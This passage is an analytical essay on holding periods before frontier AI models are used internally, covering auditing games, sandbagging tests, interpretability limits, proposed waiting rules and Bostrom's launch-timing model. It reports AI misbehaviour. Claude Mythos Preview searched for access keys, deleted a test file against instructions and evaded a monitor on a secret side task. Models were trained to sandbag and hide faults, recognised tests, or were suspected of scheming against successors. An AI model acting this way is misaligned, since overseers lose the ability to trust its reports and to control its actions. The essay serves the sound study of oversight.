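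### Explanations that fail when someone tests them

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should predict what happens when the circumstances change. Suppose a tool suggests that a model recommended a cheap hotel because the user mentioned being a student. If that is right, deleting the word "student" should often change the recommendation.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models and edits the prompts to discover what causes it. They then asked AI agents to predict the outcomes of these experiments. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript.

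This is probably the most awkward finding for people who want to hold back a model to look inside it, since anyone can read a transcript. Activations may still contain something useful. The agents may have used the tools badly, as the AuditBench agent did, and some facts about a model matter even if they don't help to predict small changes in its answers. But the finding does mean that a plausible description of what a model is "thinking" deserves little trust until someone has tested it.

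A feature's label can mislead researchers about its effect. In the Mythos Preview study, a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for access keys. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model largely stopped searching, often by explicitly refusing to continue. The feature could work as a warning, apparently by making the danger more prominent. In other contexts, features of this kind encouraged bad behaviour, so researchers can't tell from the label alone whether to suppress a feature or strengthen it.

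The tools also disagree. Anthropic's probe for test recognition was noisy and agreed only weakly with judgments based on text descriptions of the model's activations. In another case, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, despite instructions not to modify any. The text descriptions repeatedly mentioned a grader, but the SAE showed no feature for one. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because the idea recurred across about a tenth of the tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the concept. That may be correct, but the company hadn't tested whether awareness of a grader affected what the model did.

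In AuditBench, SAEs did much worse than clever prompting, and Google DeepMind also got disappointing results with SAE-based probes. But interpretability tools were important to Anthropic's agents in the Marks game. This may be because those agents could also search the training data to follow up on the tools' findings.

### Planted faults and real ones

In all these games, researchers planted the fault, usually with a short extra round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make the fault easier to find, because such training changes a small part of what the model represents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents a method that exploits this by comparing the weights before and after the extra training and keeping only the dominant direction of change, which isolates the planted behaviour. A fault that emerged gradually over months of training on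 thousands of different tasks would probably be less concentrated.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The attackers in the sandbagging game trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model that decided on its own to fail a test might write down its reasons, and a monitor could read them. The models in AuditBench were also trained not to confess, which a model with an accidental fault might not be. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

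Real audits also have no known correct answer to check the conclusions against. In the sabotage test, one of the harmless models gave a clearly false report when asked to monitor another AI. The auditor noticed but couldn't find more evidence, and he correctly didn't call the model a saboteur. In a real audit, he would never have learned that he was right. Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos Preview can't be checked this way either. After substantial investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model's reckless actions were attempts to finish its tasks and not signs of some other goal, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

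Methods that work now may not work on a human-level system. AuditBench's main results and the sandbagging game both rely on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far weaker than today's leading models. Stronger models may recognise more tests and conceal more. The early version of Mythos Preview in the 24-hour review was already noticeably better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. Investigators will improve too, especially if they can use AI agents much better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the games have not yet shown which side will improve faster.

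### What several imperfect checks are worth

A developer doesn't need a perfect inspection to make a better decision. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model has a serious hidden fault. It carries out an inspection that catches 58 percent of such faults, like the best tool in AuditBench, and for simplicity never accuses a sound model. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 9.5 percent:

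(0.20 × 0.42) / (0.20 × 0.42 + 0.80) = 0.095

With a detection rate of 22 percent, as in the hardest group of models, the chance falls only from 20 percent to about 16 percent. The 20 percent starting point is invented, but the example shows that a weak inspection provides little reassurance.

A second inspection as good as the first would bring the 9.5 percent down to about 4 percent if it missed different faults, but would add nothing if it missed the same ones. AuditBench contains evidence for both possibilities. Ordinary chat revealed excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs, and transcripts from Petri raised that to 41. For a fault involving animal welfare, Petri's transcripts lowered the figure from 60 to 37. A team that used both approaches separately would therefore catch more than it would with either alone. But almost every tool did poorly on the hardest group of models.

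Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a layered argument of this kind about the company's own models. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

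Combining checks is sensible as long as they don't share a weakness. One shared weakness could be that models recognise when they are being tested, which could have distorted every behavioural check, including those on earlier generations. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that this may happen more often than it believes. Checks that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as reading activations or reviewing the training data, are therefore worth having even when they find fewer faults in a benchmark.

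### Whether more time would help

Supporters of a holding period assume that investigators will find more faults if they have more time. This seems obvious, but there is better evidence that access helps than that time does.

In the sandbagging game, the investigators missed one sandbagger and caught it only after they were allowed to train the models. They also had 80 extra hours, which may have helped, but the evidence that exposed the model came from the training. After the game, both teams explored more methods, this time knowing the answers, and still found no strong evidence that these would have won the game. In the Marks game, the only team that failed was the one without the weights and training data, although one team's failure could also be bad luck.

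More attempts seem to help. The success rate of Anthropic's agents rose from 13 to 42 percent when the researchers pooled many runs. If each run had an independent 13 percent chance of success, about four runs would be enough to reach 42 percent, assuming somebody could recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. But agents can make these attempts in parallel, so a company can run more of them by using more computing power instead of delaying deployment for weeks.

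A longer review alone might not have predicted the incidents with Mythos Preview, though they look like the clearest case for one. In the weeks after the review, the model also had many more users, did longer tasks and worked on real computer systems, so a month of repeating the same short tests might have taught Anthropic very little. It plans to rehearse future reviews on earlier versions of a model and to run more tests inside the software its agents use. Both changes would improve a review without necessarily lengthening it, but the company's criticism of the 24-hour window suggests that one day was also too short.

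Measuring the effect of time separately would be fairly cheap. The AuditBench models are public, so researchers could give several teams the same models, tools and access, and ask for their best guesses after two hours, a day, a week and a month. If the guesses stopped improving after a week, a company would have good reason to spend the rest of a long holding period building better tools or more realistic tests.

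## How a holding period is carried out

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a model can cause serious harm even if the company never sells it. An employee might misuse it, a thief might steal the weights, or agents running on the model might sabotage the company's research. AI companies at first planned their safety tests around the release date, much as car makers crash-test a new car before selling it. That timing suits cars because most of the danger is to the people who will use them. METR wanted AI companies, at the very least, to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use.

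### Why the hold must cover internal use

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (*AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to use some of them only internally. Internal use makes commercial sense because AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that automates part of their work pulls ahead of its rivals, which helps it to automate more.

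The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* reports that by June 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's own software, up from a few percent in early 2025.

Stix and colleagues worry most about a *scheming* model, which secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. If the company unknowingly uses such a model for AI research, the model gains access to computers, code and training data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the model might try to corrupt its successor. A company that examined the model only before release could then discover the scheming, cancel the release and still have a corrupted successor in training.

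Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards than public ones. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that companies have often not put safeguards on the models they use internally. Outsiders who test the public version may therefore learn little about the one the company uses for its research.

*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use. That seems right when the purpose is to study a human-level system, since delaying only the release mainly keeps outsiders from seeing the system.

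A holding period has to include secure storage, because the model's weights can be stolen as soon as it is trained, even if its use is restricted. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic now keeps its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters.

### A procedure with a fingerprint and a clock

The most detailed procedure comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work like this:

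1. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends an outside auditor a *hash* of each one it wants to test and use.
2. The auditor records the date, which starts a waiting period of a fixed number of calendar days. A legislature would set this at 10 days to begin with, and might raise it to 90.
3. During the wait, the developer may use that checkpoint for safety testing and nothing else inside the company.
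4. Once the days have passed, the developer may put the checkpoint to work.

A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one of a trillion weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. The auditor can therefore keep a dated hash of the model without holding a copy that someone might steal. If a dispute arises later, the auditor can have the company recompute the hash from the model on its servers and check whether it matches the one on file.

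*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) describes a problem with the safety results that companies publish today: no outsider can confirm that they come from the system the company uses. Filing a hash of the model checkpoint would solve this. But a hash only identifies one file and can't show whether the company has another checkpoint that it never filed, so the auditor also needs records of what runs on the company's computers.

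#### Which models count

Under annawang's proposal, the wait applies to a model family as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. This includes checkpoints from pretraining, before the model has learned to behave like an assistant. The proposal also sets a minimum level of capability, which exempts harmless small models. A developer that wrongly claims its model is exempt would face a penalty, which annawang does not specify.

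Comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait prevents a company from avoiding the rule through many small upgrades. For example, suppose the last model to wait scored 100 on a capability test and "substantially" means more than 5 points. Models scoring 102 and 104 would be exempt, but one scoring 106 would have to wait, even though it is only 2 points better than its predecessor. A company could still get around the rule by choosing a test on which its new model improves slowly.

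#### Why training may continue

The developer may keep training the checkpoint's own weights during the holding period. annawang considered forbidding this but gives two reasons not to. If each filing interrupted training, developers would file fewer checkpoints and outsiders would see less of how the model developed. Researchers would also keep finding better training methods during the pause, so capability could jump when training resumed.

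Both reasons are sensible, but the rule then doesn't cover the damage a model can do while it is still in training. Apollo Research points out that the Hugging Face incident arose long before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. A company that trains during a hold therefore has to monitor the training too.

When training continues during a holding period, researchers may not be able to study every checkpoint closely. Suppose a developer saves a new checkpoint every day and must hold each one for 10 days before using it. After the first 10 days, its staff can switch to a new checkpoint every morning, though each will be slightly old. With ten checkpoints on hold at once, researchers would have to examine one closely and run quick comparisons on the rest.

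#### The emergency exception

In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early, for one specific incident. annawang gives the example of a harmful model already causing damage when the developer has just trained a corrected model that could counter it. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the permission.

An exception this narrow is hard to abuse for commercial reasons, since a rival's new product would not qualify. It is still risky because it deploys a barely examined model on live systems when people are least able to watch it closely.

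### How the proposed waits differ

Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on November 30, 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experiment that covers each model that "advances the frontier". In the announcement essay, Amodei suggests that a law should initially set the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the same two figures and adds that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

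The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer holding period. In the version annawang quotes, only AIs trained at least nine months ago may conduct or assist AI research and development. elifland and romeo (2026) call this a *deployment lag* in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They also allow a variant in which a company may use a newer AI if it is no more capable than the ones the company trained that long ago.

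| Proposal | Length | What the company may not do with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| annawang's rule | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Anything internal except safety testing |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Research to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's suggested law | 60 to 90 days at first | Make future frontier models more capable |
| AI Futures Project's lag | 9 months | Conduct or assist AI research and development |

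The second and third waits have the same purpose and differ mainly in length and legal force. annawang's rule can be shorter than either, but it is the only one of the four that keeps the model out of ordinary work. Under Anthropic's wording, the new model could write billing software or answer staff emails from the first day. It would not be allowed to improve its successor during the wait, but it could still delete files or search for passwords, as Claude Mythos Preview did.

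Anthropic's rule also depends on the purpose of the research, which is hard to check. For example, work on making a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both its safety and its usefulness. An auditor can check compliance with annawang's rule by looking at who ran the model and asking whether they were testing it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, complains that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days but will not adopt them unless his competitors have to do the same. This is a fair criticism of the company's consistency, but a short trial can still reveal practical problems. Lifland, who wants a longer wait, also values the 14 days as practice. During any of these waits, staff can still build the successor with older models, the best of which is only slightly weaker than the one being held, as Gould and Bostock (2026)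 point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

#### Releasing the model before using it internally

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts the waiting period but wants the public to have the model throughout it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he proposes that no company use a model to build its successor until the public has used it for at least 90 days. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, similarly wants companies to use only released models in their internal research.

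Patel argues that if a company's monitoring is too weak to stop the public from misusing a model, it is also too weak for the company to let that model build the next one. Patel also expects companies to release less as AI advances. A release requires safeguards, legal work and training for tasks that customers care about, which distract staff from building a stronger model.

Public use would probably reveal faults that a small team would miss, since millions of people try things that no tester thought of. But a model like Mythos Preview can be too dangerous to release because of what some users would do with it, even if it has no bad aims of its own. A trusted team could still study it quite safely. Patel allows companies time to build safeguards before release, so researchers could carry out a closed study first and start the 90 days afterwards.

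### Two illustrative schedules

The length of the wait determines which inspections researchers can finish. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 14-day hold contains only 10 business days, and a 10-day hold contains 6 to 8. METR received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of those weeks actively working on its tests.

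The two example schedules below are for the same hypothetical model. Both assume that the company has prepared its tools and computing power beforehand and that 20 researchers study the model full-time.

**Illustration: a 14-day hold**

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | File the hash, lock access, replay a week of old requests from the company's coding agents |
| 2–4 | Run the automated audit, fit new probes, start training a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder |
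| 5–8 | Read the worst transcripts, suppress test recognition and rerun the audit, train briefly on dangerous-ability tests to expose sandbagging |
| 9–12 | Use steering and circuit tracing on the few most suspicious cases |
| 13–14 | Write up the results, hear the outside evaluators, decide |

**Illustration: a 90-day hold**

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–14 | Do the same inspections, but use the results to plan further work |
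| 15–42 | Give outside evaluators their 20 business days, run tasks that last for weeks, let many copies work together in a sealed copy of the company's systems, plant faults in spare copies and see whether investigators find them |
| 43–63 | Trace the causes of any faults, retrain, file the new hash |
| 64–84 | Refit the tools and examine the repaired model |
| 85–90 | Settle disagreements and decide |

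In the shorter schedule, the researchers have about 1,600 working hours (20 people × 10 days × 8 hours), enough for an audit on the scale of Anthropic's full assessment of Mythos Preview. But adding people doesn't speed up every part of the work. A task that takes an agent three weeks can't fit into a two-week test, and researchers can't examine a repaired model until the repair is finished.

The 14-day study can find crude faults and justify a longer hold, but it leaves almost no time to fix anything. The 90-day study leaves time for one repair and a second inspection. The team can also use it to estimate how good its inspection is by planting faults for the investigators to find. If they find only two of ten, a clean result on the real model is weak evidence that it has no faults.

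Repairs cause a problem under annawang's rule, because retraining produces new weights with a new hash. Read strictly, the rule would start another 90 days when the company filed the repaired model on day 63, so nobody could use it until day 153. A company might then prefer to leave a fault unfixed. annawang allows that the clock could start from a checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the company finally uses, which would avoid the restart. But someone has to judge the similarity by testing the model rather than by counting the hours of extra training, because researchers in the auditing games planted serious faults with only a short extra round of training.

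Anthropic describes a cycle of this kind on its alignment blog. If auditors see signs of misalignment, the company tries to identify the cause, returns to an earlier point in the later stages of training and tries again. It repeats this until the model looks sound. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the company changes its plans and tries to explain why. Even when the model looks sound, the company deploys it with substantial monitoring. A fixed wait guarantees time for perhaps one cycle, and a difficult fault could need several.

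### Who does the work

The company's own staff will do most of the work of studying the model, because they know the training process, the tools and the history of earlier models. But they also have friends on the teams waiting to use the model, and at many companies they own shares. Stix and colleagues recommend dedicated bodies to supervise internal use, along with rules about who may use a new system and under what conditions. They also recommend that companies write a system card for selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins, rather than only writing one for the public at release.

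#### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside examiner who has access similar to an employee's inside an AI company. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to having embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work.

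They suit a holding period well because they are already there when it begins. An outsider who arrives on day 1 of a 14-day hold may spend much of it getting passwords and learning the software. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Outsiders cannot learn about these procedures by sending prompts to a model.

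The arrangement depends on how much the company lets the evaluators see. OpenAI invited Apollo, METR and two other organisations to carry out embedded assessments in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that six people from Apollo were to spend four months there, but that Apollo's head of research then complained that OpenAI had limited them to part of one model's training. OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. A company and its evaluators should agree in writing on the evaluators' access before a hold starts, because a dispute like this could easily use up 14 days.

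#### Older models

Older AI models can run the automated audit, read transcripts and write much of the software for the study. The company has used them for months and knows some of their faults. They are also available in large numbers at any hour, which matters when a study produces 100,000 transcripts.

An older model that reviews the new model's transcripts is less capable than the new model, so it may miss subtle sabotage. It may also share blind spots with the new model if the company trained both on similar data. People should therefore check a sample of the transcripts that the older model considers harmless, as well as those it flags.

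#### The new model

The safety windfall Bostrom hopes for depends partly on letting the new model help with the study. The model may be the best programmer and mathematician available, and it could find in minutes a fault in an interpretability tool that people would take days to notice. Without this help, the study will be slower, perhaps much slower.

If the AI helps with the study, the researchers would be relying on the system they are examining. If they ask it to label its own features, it could give a harmless name to one that represents deceiving its overseers. If it writes the audit software, it could leave out a test it would fail. An honest mistake could do the same damage, and the researchers might not be able to tell whether an error was deliberate.

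Companies already face this conflict. According to *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, they use unreleased models to write code that their security depends on and to analyse the results of safety tests, apparently with little monitoring.

How much researchers can use the new model's help in studying it depends on whether people can check the work more easily than they can do it. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, and Parekh reports that the company's own models did much of the searching. A reported flaw is fairly easy to confirm, because an engineer can try to exploit it. A model that overlooks a flaw on purpose is harder to catch. Similarly, researchers could let the new model suggest explanations for its behaviour and then test them by steering, but they shouldn't let it decide that a line of investigation is finished.

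Researchers can also measure how far to trust the new model as a judge of transcripts. Suppose they give it 200 transcripts and secretly include 40 that people have already found to contain cover-ups, 20 by an older model and 20 by the new model itself. If it reports 19 of the older model's cover-ups but only 9 of its own, they have a strong reason to stop using it as a judge. A good score is weaker evidence that it can be trusted, since a clever model might recognise the test.

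The waiting rules differ on whether the new model may assist with research during the holding period. annawang permits only safety testing, which would not obviously include such assistance. Parekh reports that Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety and security work throughout the 14 days. A cautious compromise would be to use only people and older models for the first round of inspection, then let the new model help with tasks whose results others can check.

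### How a hold fails

A company can follow the calendar exactly and still learn very little about the model it goes on to use.

#### Testing the wrong checkpoint

A developer might study an early checkpoint and then deploy a version trained for several more weeks. The later version could have learned new skills, or learned to hide a habit that was visible before. Testing only the final version also has a weakness, because staff may already have been using earlier ones, as they were with Mythos Preview.

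The auditor can check that the model in use has not been swapped for another by comparing its hash with that of the tested model. This will not reveal a change in the surrounding software, which supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory. A model tested without internet access might behave quite differently once it has a browser and a record of last month's work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that developers also file fingerprints of this software, together with all their checkpoints and the training data used between them. A company would then have to repeat at least some tests after a major change to any of these.

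#### Calling ordinary work a test

The most realistic way to find out whether a model sabotages code is to give it real coding tasks. Suppose researchers ask it to speed up the company's training software, then check its code for hidden faults. This is a proper safety test, but it also gives the company faster training software. If the company keeps that software, the new model has helped build its successor during the hold.

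Researchers need realistic tasks, as the incidents with Mythos Preview showed. The company can keep the tasks and quarantine the results, so that no code or research idea from the held model reaches other teams until the hold ends. Embedded evaluators could check the access records for signs of ordinary use. If 20 people are studying the model but 600 have run it, or if most of its work happens just before a product deadline, the evaluators should ask why.

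Ideas are harder to contain than files, because a researcher who sees the model solve a training problem will remember the solution and may use it without copying a line. The best protection is probably to keep the people who build the next model out of the tests altogether, although some of them will know things about the training process that the investigators need.

#### Reaching the date without a decision

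A waiting rule sets the earliest day on which the company may use the model, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the results by then. For example, on day 13 of a 14-day hold, a deception probe might give a strong signal while text descriptions of the same activations show no sign of deception. The researchers might need another week to find out which is right. If the staff who control access open the model on day 15 because the hold has expired, they are in effect approving it before that question is answered.

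A company can keep the model locked until a named board or official signs a decision and gives reasons. Before the study, it should also write down which findings would lead to repair or a longer wait, because people find it much easier to explain away a warning once hundreds of colleagues are waiting for the model.

An outside authority might enforce a holding period more firmly than the company would. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block internal training and use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that avoids secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes about how to use it, since nobody can yet measure these risks well. In a close case, the government would face the same conflicting evidence as the company but have less money at stake.

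## How long the study should last and what should end it

Proposals for a holding period run from 10 days to nine months. To choose between them, a company needs to estimate how much another month of study would reduce the danger and what would be lost by waiting. Nobody can measure either precisely, but Bostrom has calculated the best wait under a wide range of guesses.

### Deaths from waiting and deaths from launching

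Bostrom compares launching advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A better surgeon may become available if the patient waits, but the patient may die first. An AI launched too early might kill everyone, but during each year of delay, people die whom a safe AI might have saved. Launch here means full deployment of a system powerful enough to transform medicine, so the numbers are only a rough guide for a company deciding whether its staff may use a new system.

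His simplest timing model uses four quantities:

- p0 is the chance that AI kills everyone if somebody launches it now.
- g is the fraction of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.
- m0 is the yearly death rate before launch. Bostrom uses 1/40, because the average person has about 40 years left to live.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch. He uses 1/1400, on the assumption that medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

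After t years of safety work, the risk at launch is

p0 · e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

A launch at that point gives the average person this many expected years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0 · e^(−rt)) / m1

The first part counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until launch by the chance that the launch succeeds, and then by 1,400 years. The total is largest when the wait is

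t* = (1/r) · ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and safety work halves it every year. Then g is 0.5, r is about 0.693 and the expression in brackets is 5.91, so the best wait is about 2.6 years. By then the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent.

A year-by-year calculation gives nearly the same answer. The first year of waiting cuts the risk from 20 to 10 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die of other causes. The second year cuts the risk to 5 percent, while about the same share of people die. The third year would cut it by only 2.5 percentage points, roughly the share of people who would die in that time, so the best time to launch is partway through the third year.

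The table gives the best wait for other starting risks. Its last column is the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile. This risk is (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r), whatever the starting risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch once risk is down to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
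| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 6 months | 9.5 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

The longest waits come at moderate or slow rates of progress in safety work. If safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, a starting risk of 20 percent becomes very small within 1.3 years, and waiting longer gains little. If it removes only 5 percent a year, the first year lowers the risk by one percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die, so the best choice is to launch immediately and accept the full 20 percent risk. At this starting risk, waiting is worthwhile only if safety work removes more than about 9 percent of the risk each year.

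This has the alarming consequence that the worse people are at making AI safe, the more dangerous the system they should be willing to launch. If they make no safety progress at all, launching immediately is better than never launching for any risk below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a certainty of living 40 years.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. He discounts future years by 3 percent annually, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. (Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.) With a 20 percent risk that halves every year, these changes shorten the best wait only from 2.6 years to 2.3. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait varies much more. It is 8 months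 in the simple model, 2.6 years with discounting, zero once he also adds the better quality of life, and 1.1 years with all three changes.

Even people who agreed on the risk would also disagree about the date, because the best wait depends on how long they expect to live. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year, the simple formula gives a best wait of about 8 months for someone who expects to live 10 more years and 3.2 years for someone who expects to live 60 more.

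### Fast progress that runs out

Safety work is unlikely to improve at the same rate for decades. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the real system, so he divides the time after that point into phases. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next 12 months, 5 or 10 percent a year (depending on the scenario) for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

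In the scenario where the system already exists and the third phase is slow, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 percent and 6.3 years for 80 percent. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one phase ends and a slower one begins, so Bostrom's advice to pause for months or a few years depends heavily on how long he assumes the productive phases last.

The burst is also modest for a "windfall". The first 3.6 months remove about 30 percent of the risk, and the full 1.3 years remove just under half, so a starting risk of 20 percent would still be about 10.5 percent at launch.

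The waits that companies and governments are considering mostly fall within the first phase. At Bostrom's rate for that phase, Anthropic's 14-day wait would lower a 20 percent risk to about 19 percent, and a 90-day wait would lower it to about 15 percent. These figures assume that researchers can start useful work on the first day, which is more likely at companies that prepared their tools in advance.

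The death rate might also change during the pause. Bostrom thinks nearly human-level systems are at first more likely to make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, than to save many lives quickly, because new medicines need long trials. If the death rate doubled, the 1.3-year pause for a 20 percent risk would shrink to 6.6 months. If medicine somehow cut deaths to 1 in 1,400 a year before launch, the best pause for a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

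### Letting test results decide

A fixed date can't be adjusted to reflect what researchers learn during the study. In his last model, Bostrom replaces the date with a rule for when to launch and when to keep working.

In this model, the researchers don't know how dangerous the new system is. The starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers it through the same phases as before, and the researchers run a test each time the remaining risk falls by another 20 percent. The chance of failing the test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 40 percent risk fails 40 percent of the time. After each result, the researchers revise their estimate of the risk and decide whether to launch or wait.

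At Bostrom's rates, the first test comes after about ten weeks. By then, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. Passing the test lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and failing raises it to about 64 percent. The second test comes after about seven months, so the researchers have only two results by the end of the first year.

With the slow third phase, the average wait under the best rule is 1.4 years if the system's starting risk was really 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed date, tests raise the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. With a faster third phase, tests instead cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Tests are valuable in that case because they let people launch sooner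 when the system is probably safe enough.

These tests are weak. Bostrom notes that they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, though they are better at identifying clearly terrible systems. He doesn't mention that a real test also shows researchers what to fix, which is one of its main benefits.

However, repeated tests reveal more in the model than they might in reality, because each result in the model is independent evidence. A dangerous system that passes one test is just as likely to fail the next. A real system might pass every test because it recognises that it is being tested, so a company that runs one kind of test ten times shouldn't treat ten passes as ten separate reasons for confidence.

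Bostrom adds that testing is worth something only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom's model counts only people who are already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future matter enormously. Häggström also objects that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think it mad to ask. The model implies that Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote this, should be keener than most on an early launch.

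Häggström's third complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks nobody should take such a step without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection, and Bostrom's own results support it. If an early launch is good for the old and the sick but bad for the young and healthy, calculating the average person's interest can't settle who gets to decide.

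When readers made similar criticisms, Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse this way of counting, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also says in the paper that he is not advocating any particular policy. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the pauses in his tables are not recommendations.

Counting future generations can greatly change how long the study should last. In the model, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of one person in five. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future would consider the first far worse, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to rebuild. Bostrom cites his own 2003 argument that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. He also cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder, in which the best time to launch is when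 the proportional gain in safety no longer exceeds the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity.

As an illustration, suppose that this other risk is 0.1 percent a year and that a few years' delay costs almost nothing compared with the whole future. If the yearly risk from other causes is b, the best moment to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to b / (b + r). With a starting risk of 20 percent, the two ways of counting give these waits:

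| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, counting people now alive | Best wait, counting future generations | Risk at launch, counting future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | 46 years | 1.9% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years | 0.14% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 0.04% |

Slow safety progress is now a reason to wait longer rather than a reason not to wait. No company will hold a finished system for 46 years, so on this view a company facing slow progress should have delayed building the system or should scrap it.

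The rates of safety progress are guesses under either way of counting. If the risk is 20 percent, progress of 5 percent a year would mean launching today, while 50 percent a year would mean waiting more than two and a half years. No study has measured the true rate. Experiments can measure how often investigators find a planted fault, but nobody knows how to convert that into a chance of human extinction.

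Bostrom also assumes that one person could choose the best launch date, though he acknowledges that nobody has this much control. If a rival launches an equally dangerous system after eight months, the front-runner gains little by completing a 2.6-year wait. A badly managed pause can backfire in other ways too.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline for delay

In his November 2026 working paper, Gan defines a *risk ceiling*, which limits the danger of catastrophe in any month, and a *development deadline*, which limits how many months late any milestone in AI capability may arrive. The deadline represents the front-runner's lead over a rival, since a longer delay would let the rival overtake it.

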